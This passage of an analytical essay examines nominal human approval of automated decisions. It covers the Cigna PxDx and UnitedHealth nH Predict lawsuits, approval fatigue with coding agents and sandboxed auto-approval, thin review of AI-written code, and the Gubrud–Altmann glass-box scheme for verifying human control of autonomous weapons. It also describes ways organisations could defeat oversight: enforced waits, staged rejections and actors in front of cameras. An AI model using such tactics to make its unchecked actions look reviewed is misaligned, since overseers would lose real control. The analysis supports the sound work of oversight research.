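Cigna told ProPublica that the reporting was "biased and incomplete" and that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It said it created PxDx to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that the reviews happen after treatment and so do not deny anyone care. In a statement quoted in Hilton's *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims*, Cigna added that only "a small subset" of services goes through PxDx.

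Cigna gave a fuller defence in a court filing, the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025). It said that medical directors look at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information on the claim, and approve the denial if they agree. It said the doctors could work efficiently because experts had already put the medical evidence into the coverage policies. Cigna also called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and said it would not support the plaintiffs' case even if it were true.

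The dispute is partly about what the doctor is supposed to judge. A computer will almost never make a mistake in checking whether the diagnosis code appears on Cigna's list, so a doctor can add little to that check. But if the doctor is supposed to judge whether this patient needed this test, the program will be wrong whenever the patient has a good reason that the code does not express, and a doctor who never sees the patient's records can't identify those cases. By that standard, the practice the former employees described is nominal approval. The denial letter included the words "medically necessary", which suggests to a patient that a doctor has considered whether they needed the test.

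State rules require a doctor to review claims because a general policy will not suit every patient. Muney himself said that PxDx denials are "not reviewed by a doc or nurse or anything like that". Cigna could reply that doctors exercised their judgment when they wrote the policies. That is a reasonable way to decide what a plan covers in general, but it does not replace a review of each patient's claim.

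### The case against Cigna in 2026

Patients sued Cigna in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California in July 2023. The court's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) allowed part of the case to continue. Three of the six plaintiffs could not sue over the use of PxDx, because a Cigna medical officer stated that their insurance claims had never gone through it and they offered no evidence otherwise. According to the officer, Cigna sends a separate letter for each PxDx denial, and none of the three had received one. The judge also dismissed the main claim for unpaid benefits, but he let other plaintiffs argue that Cigna had breached its duty to run their plans in members' interests and had violated California's law on unfair competition.

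Two plaintiffs remain. In August 2026, both sides asked for more time in their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). By then Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages, and its last corporate witness was due to testify in mid-October. The plaintiffs plan to ask on 29 October for permission to sue on behalf of a class of patients, and the trial is set for November 2027 under the existing schedule. A similar case, *Snyder*, is under way in Connecticut. The California court has not yet decided whether Cigna's doctors reviewed the claims properly.

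After the article appeared, a committee of the House of Representatives asked Cigna for its internal legal memoranda on PxDx and for the number of denials by each medical director. Two organisations that accredit health insurers opened investigations. Cigna and the patients suing it mention no findings from these inquiries in their joint filings of 2025 and 2026.

### UnitedHealth and the predicted length of stay

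The case against UnitedHealth concerns patients who were still receiving care. UnitedHealth sells Medicare Advantage plans, private versions of the public insurance for older Americans. In 2020 it bought naviHealth, whose program nH Predict estimates how long a patient will need to stay in a nursing facility after leaving hospital. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used the estimate to decide when to stop paying.

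According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, the health news site STAT reported that managers had set clinical staff a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the predicted number of days. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If the goal applied to each patient, staff could hardly depart from the program's prediction. If it applied to the average, letting one patient stay four days longer would mean sending others home a total of about four days early. Either way, staff who followed their own judgment might miss the goal even when they were right.

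UnitedHealth denies that the program makes coverage decisions. A spokesperson for Optum, a UnitedHealth company, called it "a guide" for telling families and providers what care a patient may need (Becker's, *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*). The spokesperson said coverage decisions follow the government's Medicare criteria and the terms of the plan.

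The court dismissed several claims because federal law overrides them, but it let the plaintiffs sue for breach of contract. UnitedHealth promises in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" will make claim decisions. The plaintiffs therefore need to show that the program in effect made those decisions. A physician's signature may not be enough to prove that a physician made them.

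In March 2026, a magistrate judge in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to produce documents on whether it designed nH Predict to replace physicians' decisions, what savings it expected from buying naviHealth, and how its internal AI review board oversaw the program (*Order on Motion to Compel Discovery*, 2026). UnitedHealth must also produce records on the performance evaluations, pay and discipline of the medical directors and care coordinators who make recommendations about these stays. Those records could confirm or refute the reported 1% goal. The company does not have to produce the source code, data or rules behind the program.

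The judge also cited a 2024 Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The rise fits the plaintiffs' account, but it could also have happened if the company had told its doctors to apply the coverage criteria more strictly. Her order requires documents going back to 2017, two years before UnitedHealth says it began using the program, so that the plaintiffs can compare the company's practices before and after.

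UnitedHealth needed an extra month to collect the records, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota then reset the timetable for evidence and class certification in its *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026). By August the two sides were arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence about the premiums patients had paid, according to the *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026). The court has put off deciding who or what made the claim decisions.

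### The 90% reversal figure

In the original complaint against UnitedHealth, from November 2023, the plaintiffs alleged that more than 90% of appealed denials were reversed. This seems to be the source of the common claim that 90% of Cigna's automated denials are overturned on appeal, a figure that does not appear in ProPublica's article. The plaintiffs' figure covers only the denials that patients appealed.

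Very few patients appeal. The complaint against Cigna, quoted in InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna says 4th lawsuit still shows no evidence of improper claim denials*, alleges that roughly 0.2% of policyholders appeal denied claims. Cigna estimated in an internal document that 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. Neither figure is a count of actual appeals against PxDx denials.

Suppose an insurer denies 100,000 claims and patients win 90% of their appeals. If patients appeal 0.2% of the denials, 180 are reversed, so proven mistakes make up 0.18% of all denials. If they appeal 5%, 4,500 are reversed and the figure is 4.5%. Nobody has re-examined the other denials, so the true share of mistakes could be far higher. That share is probably below 90%, since people with strong cases have more reason to appeal. But many people with a good case will pay a bill of a few hundred dollars to avoid months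 of letters, and former Cigna employees said the company knew this.

### Laws that require a clinician to decide

California responded to automated denials with SB 1120, which took effect in January 2025. The law prohibits software from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or another qualified health professional must make that decision after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and circumstances.

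California already required a competent licensed professional to make such denials, under an older section of its health code that the plaintiffs in the Cigna case rely on. Cigna's medical directors were licensed doctors, and their names were on the letters. The new requirement to consider the patient's own history adds more, because a doctor who signs 50 denials in ten seconds without opening a file does not meet it.

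An inspector can check whether the reviewer had a licence and whether someone opened the file, but it is much harder to check whether the reviewer considered what was in it. A doctor who opened each file for 30 seconds and signed every denial would have a catch rate of zero, but the record could look compliant. SB 1120 also requires insurers to review the accuracy of their software periodically, which would help to estimate the machine error rate, e. But the law does not set a minimum share of wrong denials that the doctor must catch, or require anyone to measure that share.

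Other states' rules have the same problem. Maryland's insurance regulator told ProPublica that medical directors who were "truly rubber-stamping" the software's output would find it hard to comply with the state's requirement that they be objective and flexible. To enforce that requirement, the regulator would first have to show that they were rubber-stamping.

### Software agents that ask permission

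No such law sets how closely software developers must supervise a *software agent*, a program built on a language model that carries out a task in many steps, for example by editing files and running commands. Many agents stop and ask for the user's approval before they do something that could cause damage, which often means dozens of requests in an afternoon.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe "approval fatigue", in which users approve so many requests that they stop paying close attention. Users have to judge whether each step is safe while trying to get a job done, and the agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can read them. Experienced developers take shortcuts by assuming that an agent will do what its plan describes, or that code is correct because it passes automated tests. Mitchell and colleagues also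 warn of a feedback loop. Companies train models on human feedback, so careless approvals could reinforce the behaviour that users failed to question.

Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve about 93% of the agent's permission requests. A careful user would also approve most requests, since most commands in ordinary programming are harmless.

Anthropic responded by having its agent ask for permission less often. In late 2025 it introduced a *sandbox*, a closed-off area where the agent can work freely but cannot reach other files or the open internet. Anthropic reported that this cut permission requests by 84% in its own use. It later added a mode in which another model approves routine actions and blocks those that look dangerous.

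Fewer requests could make people check more carefully. Suppose that one request in 100 is dangerous and the sandbox removes the need for 84 harmless ones. The dangerous request is now one of 16, or about 6%. The reviewer in the earlier example, who stopped checking once the machine's error rate fell below 2.5%, would have a reason to start again. The gain depends on the sandbox working and on the 84 requests being harmless, because no person reviews those actions before they happen. The company has openly replaced some human approvals with a technical barrier, and no longer claims that a user judges all 100 requests.

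### Review of AI-written code

Programmers usually submit a change to shared code as a *pull request*, which a colleague can read, comment on and approve before it becomes part of the product. When an agent has written the change, this review may be the first time a person looks at it closely.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a mid-sized software company whose technology chief told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. It covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. By the end, the company had labelled about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI.

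| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

For every 100 pull requests the company had before, it had about 310 afterwards, while the number of reviewers grew by only half. The number of pull requests that no human reviewed rose from about 11 to about 99. People were still reviewing, and they commented on about 65 pull requests instead of 39. But they could not keep pace with the extra work, and each reviewer handled most of it by approving changes without comment.

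A silent approval can come from someone who read the code and found nothing wrong. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, those written by AI were no less likely than others to get a human review. They received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to being merged into the shared code. Reviewers do not seem to have been more careless with AI-written code than with other code. Review became thinner across the company, partly because the company had revised its rules to send some changes through automated review and approval.

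### Why flat rates prove little

The share of pull requests that the company merged into its code fell only slightly, from 91% to 85%, and the share that undid an earlier change (*reverts*) did not rise. A manager might conclude that the code was as good as before and the lost review had been unnecessary.

The merge rate is a kind of agreement rate, so it stays high if reviewers approve whatever they receive. It can also stay high when reviewers are strict, because a programmer who learns of a fault usually fixes it and the change is then merged. Reverts are more informative, but a fault leads to a revert only if someone notices it and decides to undo the change. Each row of the following invented example covers 1,000 merged changes.

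| | Faulty when submitted | Fixed in review | Faulty when merged | Noticed and reverted | Faults left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful review | 100 | 60 | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Better code, no review | 40 | 0 | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Same code, no review | 100 | 0 | 100 | 20 | 80 |

The revert rate is 2% in every row. In the last row, people notice 20% of the faults instead of 50%, and the product ends up with four times as many. People could miss more faults if nobody has read the code well enough to recognise where a problem comes from, or if everyone is too busy with new changes to look at old ones.

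He and his colleagues looked for other signs of trouble. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the same part of the company's code. They conclude that quality did not suddenly collapse, but say their measures miss incidents, slow-moving defects and code that will be hard to maintain. The automated reviewers may also have caught many faults that people used to catch. The company's figures are consistent with this but don't measure it.

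Studies of *open-source* projects, whose code anyone can read, have mixed results. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of merged pull requests written by a person together with AI had received no review or comment from anyone else, compared with about 60% of those that were closed. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five agents drew more comments on average than those written by people. The agents' pull requests were still merged faster, which the paper suggests may be because their changes are narrower and easier to assess. Comments are an unreliable measure of human attention because programs write many of them. At the company that He and colleagues studied, review bots wrote about half.

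*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) examined leading open-source AI projects up to June 2026. It found that output had risen and human review comments per line of code had fallen, with far lower rates for automated accounts. The measure would also fall if AI wrote longer code for the same task. But some people who build AI systems openly say that they read less. The paper quotes an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who wrote that "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Bodkin and colleagues argue that approving work without understanding it is meaningless. They want independent auditors to question the people responsible, who would have to explain their work without help from AI.

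### Who is harmed, and who can find out

When an insurer's doctor approves a wrong denial, the patient is harmed. At Cigna, the harm was usually a bill for a few hundred dollars, because the treatment had already taken place. A patient whose nursing care ends too early may suffer harm that a later payment cannot undo. In either case, the doctor loses nothing unless the patient appeals and the insurer objects to the mistake.

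A developer who carelessly approves an agent's command may lose her own files, so she has a stronger personal reason to check than the insurer's doctor. Approval fatigue still affects her, so self-interest is not enough to keep people attentive. When she approves faulty code for a product, the harm falls on customers, who do not know the code was reviewed and cannot demand another review. The company can undo a bad change once someone finds it, but it cannot take back private data that an agent has sent out.

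Patients have a right to appeal, which neither those customers nor the men on Lavender's list have. They receive a letter, and some can take the case to a doctor outside the company. Each successful appeal reveals a wrong recommendation that a reviewer approved. But the letter helps only patients who understand it. One plaintiff in the Cigna case received a letter indicating that PxDx had been used, though he says he learned about the practice only from ProPublica.

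Patients can also sue, and a judge can then order a company to produce records it would rather withhold. Those records may stay confidential between the parties, but this process lets an outsider with no power to punish anyone request them. Records of software agents are even easier to obtain. He and colleagues counted silent approvals in logs the company gave them, without needing a whistleblower, and anyone can study the public logs. Neither the Pentagon nor the Israeli military has released comparable records for Minab or Gaza.

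Even the company records don't show what share of the machine's errors reviewers catch. Cigna's spreadsheet has a column for the denials each doctor signed. ProPublica's article gives no count of the denials the doctors refused to sign, and nobody has published an independent re-examination of the hundreds of thousands they signed.

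## Why inspection of records and equipment does not show whether a person judged

When records show only who signed what, closer inspection seems like the obvious remedy, and arms-control researchers have worked out how it might be done for weapons. An inspector checking any human-approval rule may want to know whether the system could have acted without a person, whether a person gave the command, and whether that person judged whether the machine was right.

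Answering yes to one of these questions does not answer the others. In the welfare office, the program may be able to send refusal letters by itself even though caseworkers have approved every letter so far. A colleague's script may have used a caseworker's account to approve a refusal while she was at lunch, or she may have clicked the button herself without opening the file. An inspector can examine the software to learn what the program can do and the log to learn what was clicked, but neither contains the caseworker's reasons.

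### A weapon that changes with its software

Inspectors under older arms treaties could learn a lot from equipment. *Stepping back from the brink* (Sauer, 2021) notes that the now-defunct Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe relied on defining and counting military hardware. Nuclear inspectors can tell fuel for power stations from material for bombs by measuring how far a plant has enriched its uranium. According to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), inspectors at an AI data centre would find no such physical trace to distinguish a permitted computation from a forbidden one. Autonomous weapons raise the same difficulty. Sauer writes that almost any weapon can have autonomous functions, and that nobody can tell from the outside how far it depends on human input.

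Mark Gubrud and the physicist Jürgen Altmann explained the difficulty in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), a working paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group that was proposing a treaty against autonomous weapons. In their account, a drone that finds, tracks and ranks targets and then waits for a "go" signal already does nearly everything an autonomous weapon would do. Removing the wait could be "as simple as throwing a (software) switch". An ordinary remote-controlled drone with good sensors and a general-purpose computer might need only a new program to become autonomous.

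Inspectors could ask to read the software. In *Verification Is Possible*, Altmann (2024) expects armed forces to reject this as much too intrusive. Even if they agreed and the inspectors found nothing, the armed forces could upload a different version soon afterwards. He therefore considers it "virtually impossible" to confirm in advance that a weapon cannot attack by itself. A ban on all armed uncrewed vehicles would be easier to check, because inspectors could look for bomb bays, weapon mounts and guns. But around 40 countries already own armed drones, and Altmann does not expect them to give them up.

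Testing might expose a state that is preparing to cheat if it has no autonomous weapons yet. Gubrud and Altmann argue that powerful autonomous weapons would need extensive development and testing in autonomous mode, which would be hard to hide. This is less reassuring where an army already owns weapons with such a mode. Altius drones, for example, can fly a whole mission alone, but their operators are supposed to decide on each target. Testing them in autonomous mode is lawful, and a breach consists of using the wrong setting during an actual operation.

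### The glass-box scheme

Altmann disputes the judgment of an American government commission on AI that arms control for AI-enabled weapons is "currently technically unverifiable". He and Gubrud gave up on confirming in advance what a weapon can do and proposed checking afterwards whether a person had commanded each attack. The version Altmann restated in 2024 works as follows.

1. While the operator selects a target and orders the attack, the control station records the video and data on the screen, a camera view of the operator's hands on the controls, and the commands. It also records who the operator and the responsible commander are. The armed forces keep this recording.
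2. A computer runs the recording through a *hash function*, which produces a short code, the hash. Changing a single bit of the recording would give a different hash, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the recording.
3. A "glass box" on the console stores the hash and the time of the command. Gubrud and Altmann chose the name because, unlike a black box, the device would have hardware and software that everyone could examine.
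4. The console sends its code to another glass box on the weapon, which also notes when the weapon fires. The command must carry an earlier time than the shot. The code's presence on the weapon shows that the two were in contact.
5. Inspectors from a treaty organisation regularly collect the codes and check that the boxes work.
6. Months later, the organisation asks for the original recording of certain attacks, chosen at random or because something looked suspicious. It computes the hash again and compares it with the one it has held since the attack.

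Suppose an operator approves a target two seconds after it appears, and the army later edits the recording to make the gap look like a minute. The edited recording would give a different hash from the one the organisation holds, so the organisation would know that someone had changed it. A spy who stole all the organisation's hashes would learn nothing useful about the attacks.

The hash can reveal changes made to a recording after the computer calculates it, but it does not prove that the recorded scene was genuine. A state could put an actor in front of the camera while a program sent the command, although it would have to prepare the false scene before the shot, which is much harder than editing a video afterward. Gubrud and Altmann concede that it is difficult to prove that a particular person gave a command. They suggest putting identity codes on physical keys that the weapon needs to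 work, but people can lend keys. A weapon without a glass box would leave no codes, so states would have to register every remotely operated weapon, and inspectors would have to notice attacks by unregistered ones.

Despite these gaps, the scheme is a good way to check whether a person gave the command, because a cheat would have to deceive the camera, the console and the weapon in the right order and at the right times. The scheme also looks affordable. Altmann says armed forces already routinely record their remote-controlled attacks, and he expects the additional cost to be negligible compared with that of the weapons.

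### What a recording shows about judgment

The screen recording also contains some evidence about judgment. If an operator approves an attack two seconds after a complicated scene appears, nobody studied the scene. Two seconds may be enough for an obvious case, so the inspector has to compare the time taken with the difficulty of the decision. The recording also limits what the operator can claim to have known. If such a recorder had run at the desks of the officers who described Lavender, it would have shown whether they spent 20 seconds on each man and whether they opened the intelligence about him.

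A minute of inattention would leave no such sign. Suppose two operators each look at the same image for a minute and then approve, but one compares it with the map while the other thinks about the end of her shift. Their hand movements, screens and commands could be identical. An eye-tracking camera would record where they looked, but people can look straight at a flaw and miss it. The dermatologists who deferred to a wrong answer from a chatbot had often examined its sources and found them convincing.

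An army that knows inspectors will look at how long each approval took can make its operators wait before approving. If a real check takes ten minutes, an operator can handle six cases an hour, while one who waits a required minute and then approves without checking can handle 60. The wait removes near-instant approvals, the most visible sign that nobody checked, and the army is still ten times faster than one that checks.

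Altmann names two signs that should make the treaty organisation suspicious: a reaction on the battlefield that seems too fast for a person, and a swarm of drones that splits into more independent groups than any realistic number of operators could control. He would also collect witness accounts and search the internet. These signs are useful against an army that has removed people from the decision, particularly since it could avoid the first only by slowing down, which would give up much of the military advantage. They would not expose an army whose operators are all at their consoles, approving at a human pace whatever the software proposes.

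Gubrud and Altmann's draft rules require more than this evidence. The commander must have enough information to tell combatants from civilians "without relying on machine assessment, target recognition or preprocessing of raw data", and must otherwise hold fire. The operator must take an unmistakable action to order the attack, and another to select the target if there is any doubt about which one is meant.

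If a rule barred operators from receiving a machine's recommendations, a screen recording could settle part of the question of whether they judged. Operators cannot rubber-stamp a recommendation they never receive, and the recording would show whether software had drawn a box around a vehicle and labelled it a tank. But the rule would forbid the kind of help that armies buy targeting software to get. An operator could also read the recommendation on another screen, outside the camera's view.

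Altmann concludes that inspectors could check "with an adequate degree of certainty" whether each attack was under meaningful control by an accountable person. His conclusion seems fair as to whether a person gave the command, once engineers have built and tested the boxes. But he claims too much about meaningful control, unless "meaningful" requires only that an identifiable person saw the scene and gave the order. By his own account, researchers have yet to study systematically how states could cheat and how to stop them, develop rules for weapons that destroy themselves in the attack, or decide how to treat automatic defences against incoming missiles.

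The scheme also starts late in the chain of decisions. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026), an article by an American army lawyer, describes three systems that the US Army demonstrated in 2020. TITAN gathers and enriches data from many sources, Prometheus recognises threats in the data and produces coordinates, and FIRESTORM matches targets with weapons. None of them is a weapon, so Directive 3000.09 does not cover them, and a glass box on the weapon would record only what happened after they had finished. A recording of the crew that launched the missiles at Minab might have shown people carrying out a properly authorised order, while the outdated database entry lay several steps earlier in the chain.

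### Why agreement rates mislead

An inspector who cannot see judgment in a recording may look instead at how often reviewers reject recommendations. Rejections are easy to count, and reviewers who reject some recommendations appear to be thinking.

Suppose 20 of a machine's 1,000 recommendations are wrong, an error rate, e, of 2%. A careful reviewer with a catch rate, h, of 80% and a false-alarm rate, f, of 1% rejects 16 of the wrong recommendations and about 10 of the right ones, about 26 in total. A colleague who rejects 26 at random has the same agreement rate, 97.4%, but catches an average of only 0.52 wrong recommendations (2% of 26).

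The agreement rate mixes three quantities:

agreement rate = 1 − e × h − (1 − e) × f.

Many combinations of machine accuracy and reviewer accuracy give the same agreement rate. If the machine were wrong in 10% of cases and a reviewer caught only a quarter of its errors and raised no false alarms, the agreement rate would be 97.5%. That is almost the same as the careful reviewer's rate, but 75 errors in every 1,000 cases would get through instead of four.

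The agreement rate can sometimes expose bad review, but only if inspectors know e, the machine's error rate. Reviewers cannot catch more errors than the number of recommendations they reject, so h, the share of errors they catch, can be no higher than the share of recommendations they reject divided by e. If the machine is wrong in 2% of cases and reviewers reject only 0.5% of its recommendations, they catch at most a quarter of its errors. No agreement rate can prove good review, because reviewers could produce any rate by rejecting recommendations at random.

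An inspector who knew the truth about each case could quickly tell the two reviewers apart by checking whether five of the 26 rejected recommendations were wrong. If the reviewer was careful, about three of the five would be wrong. If the reviewer rejected recommendations at random, there would be about a 10% chance that any of the five were wrong.

Inspectors have difficulty checking decisions against the facts because the inspected organisation usually holds the evidence. A regulator can still demand a claimant's file from a welfare office or ask the claimant directly, and an outside doctor can re-examine an insurer's denials. In war, the intelligence on a target belongs to the army that attacked it. The attack may have destroyed other evidence, and the people on the ground may be dead. If inspectors had compared the approval of the Minab school as a target with the American target database,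 they would have scored it as correct, because the database listed the site as military. To find the error, they would have needed satellite images or another source that the reviewers had not relied on.

The organisation could also stage rejections by putting 16 absurd recommendations into the queue and telling the reviewer to refuse them. An inspector who re-examined the rejections would find that most were justified. A planted error tests the reviewer only if the reviewer doesn't know about it.

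### How many cases an inspector would need

Inspectors cannot re-examine everything, so they take a sample. Suppose a share s of all approvals is nominal, and the inspector recognises a nominal approval with chance r when she examines one. Each randomly chosen case then exposes a nominal approval with chance s × r and fails to do so with chance 1 − sr. The chance that all k cases in her sample fail to expose one is (1 − sr) multiplied by itself k times. The chance of exposing at least one is therefore

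P = 1 − (1 − sr)^k.

The table shows how many cases she needs for a 95% chance of exposing at least one nominal approval, if one approval in ten is nominal.

| Chance of recognising a nominal approval (r) | Cases needed (k) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 29 |
| 0.1 | 299 |
| 0.01 | 2,995 |
| 0 | No number is enough |

When sr is small, the answer is roughly 3 divided by sr. A treaty organisation can raise k by hiring inspectors or demanding more recordings, but if r is zero, the evidence shows nothing, and an inspector could examine every approval an army has ever given without exposing a nominal one.

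The value of r depends partly on the army. Suppose half of its nominal approvals take two seconds and the inspector recognises all of these, while the other half take a minute and she recognises none. Then r is 0.5, and she needs 59 cases. If the army then requires every approval to take at least a minute, r falls to zero, even though the share of nominal approvals is the same.

The formula also assumes that the inspector never mistakes a genuine approval for a nominal one. If she wrongly suspects 1% of genuine approvals, she will suspect about three in a sample of 299 from an entirely honest army. If 10% of an army's approvals are nominal and she recognises a tenth of those, she will suspect about six in a sample of the same size. Six is a weak basis for an accusation, since an honest army would produce six or more about one time in twelve, but she can still use the sample to decide where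 to look more closely.

A regulator inspecting an insurer can review 299 files in a few weeks, but a treaty organisation would need 299 recordings of real attacks, and a government would have to agree to hand over each one.

### Secrecy

Altmann designed the scheme around that reluctance. Inspectors who watched attacks as they happened could get in the way, and an enemy could learn from what they saw. The state therefore keeps its recordings at first, gives the treaty organisation only their hashes, and hands over the originals once they no longer affect the fighting, probably within about a year. In the 2013 version, the state could choose which verified details of an attack to reveal.

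This compromise is better at showing that an operator gave a command than at showing whether she used judgment. An army reveals little by showing her hands and when she pressed a button. But to assess whether she had good reason to press it, inspectors would need to see what she knew, which may include intercepted calls, an informant's reports or full-resolution images from a secret camera. An army has the most reason to withhold this material, and even a long delay before releasing it does not help if the informant is still in place.

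Inspectors may also hesitate to use the powers they have. Altmann would let the treaty organisation request recordings "on challenge", when there are doubts about an attack. The Chemical Weapons Convention authorises challenge inspections, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) reports that none has taken place. Requesting recordings at random might be easier, because a request would not amount to an accusation.

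Governments could try a smaller version before any treaty exists. Altmann suggests that a trusted intermediary could hold the hashes and confirm, when asked, that a recording is authentic. A state falsely accused of letting its drones attack by themselves could then release a recording that others would believe, though a state with something to hide could decline to release anything. Altmann does not know whether states will choose to publish their recordings, even after a long delay.

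States keep some rules that nobody inspects. Gubrud and Altmann point to the bans on expanding "dumdum" bullets and blinding lasers, which states regularly respect although the bans have no compliance measures. But Sauer describes blinding lasers as an exotic niche that armies could give up without losing much. He thinks autonomy is much harder to forgo, because armies expect it to speed up attacks and let one person run many weapons. Nominal approval offers some of the same gains, and it is harder to notice than the injuries blinding lasers cause.

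### Standards that do not say what counts

Even an inspector who had every recording and knew the truth about every case would need a standard to compare them with. The phrase "human in the loop" is too broad to serve as one because, as DiNapoli points out, it covers even a person who presses "fire" whenever a red light comes on.

His example is the US Army's C-RAM, a gun system that detects incoming rockets and shells and shoots them down. An operator certifies the target, but usually has very little time before the gun fires. A former operator said that the person "just presses the button" that authorises the weapon to track and destroy the projectile. An inspector could film all of this and still not know whether to report a breach. Gubrud and Altmann would not require a human command for such defences if people supervise them and human reactions are too slow. Someone applying a rule that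 requires only a human "in the loop" might count pressing the button as compliance, while some critics would say that nobody was in the loop.

States have not agreed on a definition of meaningful human control either. DiNapoli compares four proposals, from ICRAC, the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), the campaign group Article 36 and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). The table separates the parts an inspector could check from those that depend on what happened in the operator's mind.

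| Proposal | Open to inspection | Depends on the operator's mind |
|---|---|---|
| ICRAC, 2014 | Time to deliberate; a way to stop the attack | "Active cognitive participation" |
| CNAS, 2015 | Information supplied; testing and training | "Informed, conscious decisions" |
| Article 36, 2016 | Reliable technology; a chance to intervene | Timely human judgment |
| ICRC, 2017 | Limits on targets, area and duration; a way to intervene | Understanding of the weapon and its surroundings |

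Under DiNapoli's own, simpler baseline, control is generally meaningful if a person "maintains the ability to understand and shape" the system's outcomes. He wants the Pentagon to apply this baseline to software that proposes targets as well as to weapons, which would close the gap around systems like Prometheus. An inspector could examine the display and the training to test whether an operator has that ability, but could not tell from them whether the operator uses it.

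Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), writing for ICRAC, say meaningful human control has a "constructive ambiguity" that makes dialogue easier, since states can discuss it without first settling what an autonomous weapon is. But the same ambiguity leaves inspectors with nothing definite to enforce. Cook, in *Taming Killer Robots*, a paper from the US Air Force's Air University, calls the standard useless and potentially harmful unless someone refines it. He proposes judging each system by time, geography and discernment. Inspectors could at least measure compliance with limits on time and area.

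However, a single precise standard might be wrong for many weapons. In Sauer's comparison, a frigate's defences can fire by themselves at incoming missiles for short periods on the open sea and still count as under human control, because people chose those limits. A computer-aided gun on a tank in a city would need a person who understands the scene to trigger every shell. Inspectors would therefore need a different standard for each kind of weapon and setting, and states would have to negotiate them all.

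### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes adding secure devices to AI chips that could confirm or enforce rules about how people use the chips. In a drone, such a device might verify which restrictions on behaviour the makers have programmed, such as a rule against firing without a human command. This would address the software switch directly, because the chip could block the new program.

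The paper calls this application speculative. A state could replace the chip with an unrestricted one when war breaks out, and preventing that is "a very difficult problem". Its companion, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), adds that nobody yet knows how to translate such commitments into rules that a chip can check, or how to verify them without revealing other facts about the weapon. A chip might have trouble determining even whether it is controlling a drone. It could more easily check that a command carries an operator's digital signature, but that signature could come from a program with access to the operator's key or from an operator who approves everything.

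Researchers are also trying to explain what happens inside AI models. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) contrasts AI with nuclear arms control, where trained experts can check physical measurements against objective standards. It finds that methods for interpreting neural networks are not yet mature enough to produce evidence that experts would generally accept as conclusive. Better methods might show why a machine recommended a target, and so help estimate its error rate, but they would not show why the operator agreed.

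*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes saving the logs of AI systems, but notes that technical methods can often verify only narrow claims. Whistleblowers and interviews could help to check looser commitments, such as a promise to follow certain safety practices. A commitment to "appropriate human judgment" is at least as loose. An operator could tell an interviewer that her unit lets the compulsory minute run out and then approves whatever is on the screen, which inspectors could not learn from the glass boxes.

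## Why the people involved do not report it

An operator can tell an interviewer that her unit approves whatever is on the screen only if she has noticed this and is willing to say so. Reviewers whose attention has drifted often haven't noticed. Those who know they aren't checking have strong reasons to keep quiet, and their superiors may see little more than a count of approvals.

### Reviewers who believe they checked

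A caseworker can remember whether she opened a file, but she cannot tell from memory what share of the machine's mistakes she caught. Approving a wrong decision felt the same to her as approving a correct one.

The caseworker can still say why she approved a particular case. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that such explanations are often guesses. In one of their studies, 52 shoppers examined four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and picked the best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, but nobody gave position as a reason, and when asked directly, nearly everyone denied that it mattered. Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people answer such questions with a plausible theory of why anyone would make that choice. The caseworker has such a theory on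 her screen, where the program has already listed reasons for refusing the claim.

Other psychologists thought the conclusion too broad. Smith and Miller objected in 1978 that the effect of position showed up only when researchers compared many shoppers, so no single shopper could be expected to know about it. Ericsson and Simon argued in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that people describe their thoughts fairly accurately while doing a task, and much less accurately when someone later asks them for reasons. This helps researchers who can have reviewers think aloud more than it helps a regulator who asks about an approval months afterwards.

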